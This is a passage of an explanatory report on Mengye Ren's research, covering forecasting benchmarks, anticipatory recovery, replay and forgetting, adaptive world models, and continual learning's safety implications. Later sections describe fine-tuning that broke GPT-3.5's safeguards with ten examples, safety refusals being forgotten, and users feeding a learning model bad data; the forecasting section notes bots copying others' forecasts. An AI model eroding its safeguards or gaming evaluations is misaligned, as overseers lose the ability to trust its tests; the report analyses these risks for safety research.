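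Shortcuts that stay the same from year to year wouldn't cause a decline, but they make a high score on Daily Oracle weak evidence of forecasting skill.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of forecasting because it ignores confidence. Suppose two forecasters consider an event that then happens, and one gave it a 51% chance and the other 95%. Both count as correct. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), separates them:

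$$(0.51-1)^2=0.2401 \qquad (0.95-1)^2=0.0025$$

Daily Oracle's accuracy scores don't measure whether a model is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Someone using the model's forecasts to make decisions would need to know whether it is calibrated.

### The case against prediction-market questions

Many forecasting datasets take their questions from prediction markets and other forecasting sites. Dai and colleagues examined an existing collection of 50,343 such questions. In a random sample of 50, only 28% were well defined. The others had no clear date, were too personal (such as whether the person asking would reach a certain chess rating) or made little sense. The collection averaged only 40 questions a month before October 2022, and the mix of topics changed over time, with more sport in later years. A benchmark built this way also depends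 on people continuing to submit good questions.

These are reasonable objections if the aim is to follow one model's accuracy over five years. But when Dai and colleagues tested models on the market questions, they found no clear trend. They attribute this to noise, and they may be right, since their filtered and balanced version had just 3,232 questions. Even so, the decline hasn't been reproduced on questions people wrote before the events, and some of it could be specific to generated questions.

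Market questions can leak answers too. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model answering it in 2025 could infer that the answer is no, because she wouldn't have turned 100 until 2026, so a "yes" couldn't yet be known.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

In May 2026 the project page by Dai and colleagues still described Daily Oracle as updated daily, but the analysis on the page stopped at December 2024 and the models named there were those from the paper. Daily Oracle is therefore of little use for judging how well current models forecast.

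Daily Oracle also generates each question after the event, a limit that daily updates can't remove. A model with free access to the web could look up the answer, and restricting a search engine to old pages doesn't reliably prevent this. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, and got prominent results about US politics, an association that comes from the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Daily Oracle's retrieval is safer because it ranks articles by keywords in a dated archive. Even so, the most trustworthy method is to write questions before the events happen and wait for the outcomes.

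*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions, some from forecasting markets and some generated from templates. The benchmark compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Paleka and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses. In a set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts, and a model can do well on market questions by copying the market's forecast.

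In July 2026 Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, responded with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). Bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup.

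Sports forecasting is a narrower test with quick answers. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, compared four models' forecasts with a bookmaker's for the tournament's 104 matches. No model could have learned the results in training, because the matches hadn't taken place.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a broader contest between bots and ten professional forecasters. For the spring 2026 round, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten bots that did best on one set of questions and compared them with the professionals on another 99, which reduced the chance that the chosen bots were just lucky. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

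The professionals won by 1.25 points per question in spring, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. They won again in summer, by 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A gap that small could easily be luck (p = 0.935), though this doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Four individual professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

These contests don't contradict Daily Oracle's main finding. The bots that did well used recent models and current news. The top bot in spring ran several news searches in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Dai and colleagues measured how a single model performs as it gets older, and gave it at most a few articles to update its information.

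## Continual learning research and Ren's public views

Much of Ren's research is about how a model can keep learning without forgetting what it has already learned. Two papers he co-wrote found, unexpectedly, that a model can recover forgotten material without retraining on it and that replay can make forgetting worse.

### Recovery before a document returns

Developers usually train language models on documents in random order. People's experience is more repetitive, as when someone showers, eats breakfast and gets dressed every morning. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones, Mozer and Ren (2024) imitated this repetition by fine-tuning models on the same documents in the same order several times.

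They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and news articles that weren't in Pythia's original training data. In the main experiment, they trained the model on 100 articles one at a time, with ten gradient steps on each, and went through the list five times. After each article, they measured the model's loss on all 100. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the article's actual words.

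Training on the first article cut its loss sharply, and the loss then rose gradually as the model trained on other articles, which is ordinary catastrophic forgetting. But on the second pass, the loss on the first article peaked after about 60 articles and then began to fall. Before the article appeared again, the model with 1 billion parameters had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass. The other articles showed the same pattern, which Yang and colleagues call *anticipatory recovery*. The model never saw two articles together, so it couldn't have learned their order directly from the text.

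In Zhao and colleagues' interleaved training, bias came back once the model saw biased data again. Here the improvement comes before the document does.

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues average three losses over all the documents: the loss just after training on a document, the highest loss before it returns, and the loss just before it returns. The recovery score is

$$\text{recovery score}=\frac{\text{highest loss}-\text{loss just before return}}{\text{highest loss}-\text{loss just after training}}$$

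If the loss is 1 after training, climbs to 3 and then falls to 1.8, the score is 1.2/2, or 0.6. A score of 0 means the loss was still at its peak when the document came up again.

As a control, Yang and colleagues kept the first article in place and shuffled the others on every pass. The loss on the first article then kept rising until the article came up again, so repetition alone doesn't produce the effect.

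Larger models recovered more, and the recovery score rose sharply between the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. Networks that started from random parameters also showed the effect, though more weakly, and only if they were wide and deep enough. More gradient steps on each document strengthened it, while longer documents and frozen layers weakened it. Yang and colleagues concluded that the effect requires a model to fit each document well before moving on to the next.

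They also measured the loss on each document just before training on it, which matters for a system that has to act on whatever comes next. The table gives the average over the second to fifth passes:

| Model size | Fixed order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

The fixed order did better at every model size. Larger models have higher recovery scores, but the largest model had the highest loss in both columns. The score measures recovery as a proportion of what the model forgot, so a model can score well and still remember less than a smaller one.

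### Why the loss falls early

The evidence favours the explanation that neighbouring documents become similar inside the network, so that training on one also helps with those around it. This is simpler than the explanation suggested by the word "anticipatory", that the network predicts what is coming. When Yang and colleagues reversed short stretches of the order, training on a document helped with the one before it nearly as much as with the one after it, which is hard to explain as prediction.

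They built a toy model to show how this could happen. Each document is a fixed vector $x_i$. A matrix $P$, which changes slowly, gives the document a position $Px_i$, and a vector $w$ changes quickly. In the simplest version the loss is

$$\ell_i=\tfrac12\lVert Px_i-w\rVert^2$$

Training on document $i$ first changes $P$ slightly, which moves $Px_i$ towards $w$, and then moves $w$ all the way to $Px_i$. At the start of each document's turn, $w$ is still at the previous document's position, so each document moves a little closer to its predecessor. After many passes the positions form a ring in training order. As $w$ travels round the ring, it gets farther from a given document for about half the circuit and then closer again, so the loss on that document rises and then falls. If the order changes on each pass, each document's predecessor changes too, so no stable ring can form.

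The real models showed something similar. When Yang and colleagues reduced the last layer's parameters to three dimensions, the parameters traced a helix during training, making one full turn per pass through the documents. They also shuffled everything between the first and last of 25 documents and still saw some recovery on the first, which still followed the same document. In another test, they kept 20 documents in a fixed order and added 20 to 100 new ones after them on each pass, and documents 2 to 20 still recovered.

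Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the toy model doesn't explain why the effect is stronger in language models than in image classifiers. They also ran most of their variations in a single setting. Real training data rarely repeats so neatly, although the effect persisted when they hid some words at random or shifted which part of an article the model saw.

### When replay makes forgetting worse

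Replay usually reduces forgetting, but Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* that it can also make forgetting worse. The other authors are Ren, Andreas Tolias, Richard Zemel (one of Ren's doctoral advisers) and Toniann Pitassi.

They study linear regression, in which the model multiplies each input by a parameter and adds up the results. The data has no errors, and one set of parameters fits every task perfectly. But each task has too few examples to determine all the parameters, so many sets of parameters fit it. Gradient descent ends at the set nearest to where training started, which may not fit the earlier tasks.

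Three examples are enough to show the problem. Take a model with three parameters, all starting at zero. The first task has two examples, A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), both with a correct output of 0. The starting model already gets these right. The second task has one example, C = (0, 1, 0), with a correct output of 1. The result depends on which examples from the first task the developer replays while training on C:

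| Replayed | Final parameters | Output for A | Output for B | Total squared error on first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| A | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| B | (−0.8, 1, −0.4) | −0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| A and B | (0, 1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning C disturbs B because the two overlap, but A has nothing in common with C and stays correct. Replaying B corrects it by changing the first and third parameters, but A depends on the first, so A now has a larger error than B had. Replaying one example chosen at random gives an average error of 0.54, which is still worse than no replay. Replaying both A and B removes the error.

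Mahdaviyeh and colleagues extend this to a worst case by putting A in every earlier task and B in only one. With 100 earlier tasks and the numbers above, average forgetting is about 0.004 without replay and 0.64 if the developer replays B. Their second theorem shows that for some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average, so the harm doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of example.

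The theorem shows only that such pairs exist, not that they are common or that replay is usually harmful. Replaying some examples from the same tasks would reduce forgetting. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also prove that replay can't hurt if there was no forgetting to begin with, and that it can't hurt on average if two tasks are far enough apart by a geometric measure.

Their experiments extend the result to small neural networks, including some that classify handwritten digits. When a network learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replay consistently helped. When it learned 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7, replaying two examples increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues suspect that, because 0 and 6 look so alike, the result depends heavily on which examples are replayed.

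None of these experiments used a language model, and replay has worked well in some experiments that did. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model with 2 million parameters learned four simple tasks in turn, including sorting and addition. Replaying the model's own generated examples eliminated forgetting. This result is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only a general guarantee.

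Average forgetting may be the wrong measure for safety. *Replay on Demand* (2026) measured forgetting separately for each source of a language model's earlier training data. Replaying a fixed amount of that data reduced forgetting overall, but the model generally still forgot the same sources most. If refusals of dangerous requests are among the things a model forgets most, a good average could hide their loss. The paper's method concentrates replay where forgetting is worst, which seems better suited to safety examples than adding a fixed share of old data.

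### New words and changing surroundings

Ren's group has also worked on learning from very little data. CoLLEGe, by Ryan Teehan, Brenden Lake and Ren (2024), is a method for teaching a language model a new word from a few example sentences or a definition. According to the Agentic Learning AI Lab's *Research* page, the method generates an embedding for the word. The researchers train CoLLEGe to produce embeddings that help the model predict later sentences containing the word. It succeeded at tasks such as verbal reasoning and inferring definitions without being trained on them. A developer could use a method like this to add words without a full round of fine-tuning for each one.

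A more recent project deals with *world models*, which predict the result of an action so that a robot or other agent can plan. Developers normally stop training a world model before they use it, so a change in lighting or in the shape of an object can make the agent's plans fail. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) lets the model keep learning while the agent plans. Its other authors are Ren and Yann LeCun, another founder of modern neural network research. The agent plans a series of actions, carries out the first part and observes the result. It then adjusts the model to reduce the error in the model's recent predictions, and plans again. Each adjustment adds very little time because it is a single gradient step on the network's last layers, using the five most recent observations.

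In a simulated task of pushing blocks to a target, this nearly doubled the model's success rate on shapes absent from its training data. It also helped with blurred, noisy and dark images, but helped much less when the block or the target marker was changed to red, probably because the model relied on colour to tell them apart.

AdaJEPA keeps learning after training only within a single attempt at a task, although NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) calls it "A World Model That Keeps Learning After Training Ends". Each attempt starts from the same pretrained model, and a later paper, *Adapt for Planning, not just Prediction* (2026), also describes this reset. Continual learning in the full sense requires a model to adapt quickly, as AdaJEPA does, and also to accumulate what it learns across attempts, which AdaJEPA does not do.

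### Ren's talks and podcast interview

Ren has argued for continual learning in several talks. In the abstract for one at the Flatiron Institute, he wrote that today's models acquire knowledge mainly through offline training and then adapt mostly through in-context learning, using information in the prompt without changing their parameters. He called it "crucial" to give them lifelong, human-like learning abilities. He made the same case in the abstract for a February 2026 talk in NYU's *CDS Seminar Series*, adding that models should be able to consolidate new concepts after release. He had raised a similar objection in his 2021 talk, before chatbots were widespread.

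These abstracts are about capability and don't mention safety, but the Agentic Learning AI Lab's *Adaptive Agents and Foundation Models* web page describes the ability to absorb new knowledge continuously as "also valuable for third-party customization, personalization, and safety alignment". The page doesn't explain how, but it lists the ForgetFilter paper among the lab's work in this area. An adaptable model would be easier to correct when someone finds a fault, but it would also learn more easily from a customer's abusive chat logs, so adaptability helps safety only if someone controls what the model learns from.

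Ren discussed broader questions in *Intelligence in an Open World*, an episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck released on 20 May 2026. The hosts, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Allen Roush, write in their show notes that the conversation covered why intelligence has to be defined in open environments, where an agent meets situations nobody planned for, and why scaling up one centralised model isn't enough. They also discussed smaller models that build up experience instead of working everything out again each time.

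The hosts attribute one remark on creativity directly to Ren: "we haven't understood creativity yet and we're already prepared to hand it over". The rest of the summary is in the hosts' words, and it doesn't separate Ren's opinions from theirs.

The episode also has chapters on what alignment means and on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too extensive for people to check. Another chapter covers where Ren stands between Hinton, who has warned that AI could escape human control, and LeCun, who thinks such fears are overblown. The three chapters last four minutes in total. The show notes list these topics but not Ren's answers, so they don't show how he defines alignment, whether he expects stronger models to make oversight easier, or whose view of the risk he finds more convincing. His choice of co-authors doesn't settle that last question,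 since he has written one paper with Hinton and several with LeCun.

### Restricting open models

In the ForgetFilter paper, Zhao, Ren and three colleagues consider it vital to restrict the release of open-source models. Their experiments give this some support. A company that hosts fine-tuning can filter a customer's data or refuse the job. Once people can download a model's parameters, they can train it on anything, and nobody can make them filter the data first or recall the copies.

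The best counterargument is that outside researchers need open models to find and fix these problems. Zhao and colleagues developed ForgetFilter on GPT-2 and LLaMA, and Yang and colleagues used Pythia, all of which researchers could run and retrain on their own machines. A company's fine-tuning service wouldn't have let them inspect the parameters or control every training step. Keeping models closed also doesn't stop harmful fine-tuning through companies' own services.

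Meta tried a compromise in 2023 by giving the parameters of the first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them online within about a week. Since then OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and others have openly released much stronger models, including GPT-OSS-20B, which He and colleagues trained on insecure code. A restriction introduced in 2026 would not affect those models, so the case for restricting the next open model depends on how much more harm it would make possible than the ones people already have. That case is strong for a model that could substantially help someone build a weapon, and much weaker for one the size of those in the ForgetFilter experiments.

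### Whether a safety test stays valid

Developers test a model for safety before release, but the result applies to the parameters it had then, and those change if the model keeps learning. A small amount of training may be enough to weaken its safeguards. According to a LessWrong post on catastrophic forgetting and safety erosion, Qi and colleagues broke through GPT-3.5's safeguards in 2023 by fine-tuning it on ten examples. A model that learned from its users every day would see far more examples, and some users would deliberately supply bad ones.

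In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of Alignment Forum posts, Subramani, Arike and colleagues address this problem, which they consider underexplored even though many people regard continual learning as a key ability that language-model agents still lack. They ask which current safety techniques will predictably get worse as agents improve at continual learning, in what settings the risks might appear, and what developers can do now, before anyone knows what form these agents will take.

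An agent's new knowledge is much easier to inspect if the agent saves notes to a file, which a person can read and delete, than if it changes its parameters. Parameter changes spread what it learned across many numbers, so the developer mostly has to infer what changed from the agent's behaviour. If each user had a personal model, a developer with a million users could end up with a million slightly different models to test.

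Anticipatory recovery suggests a possible weakness in the obvious precaution of repeating safety tests after every update. Suppose a company retrains its chatbot on logs that follow a weekly pattern, with most of the abuse arriving on Mondays. The model might have largely forgotten the abuse by Thursday but recovered some of it by Sunday, so tests on those two days could give different results. Yang and colleagues trained on news articles and measured loss, and unsafe behaviour may not follow the same curve. It would be fairly easy to check by repeating their experiment with some unsafe documents in the cycle and testing the model's answers at several points.

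A developer can also limit how far a model drifts by regularly resetting it to a version that has passed its tests, much as AdaJEPA does after each attempt. But each reset erases everything useful the model has learned since that version. To keep some of it, the developer would need a filter to select which experiences are safe to train on again.
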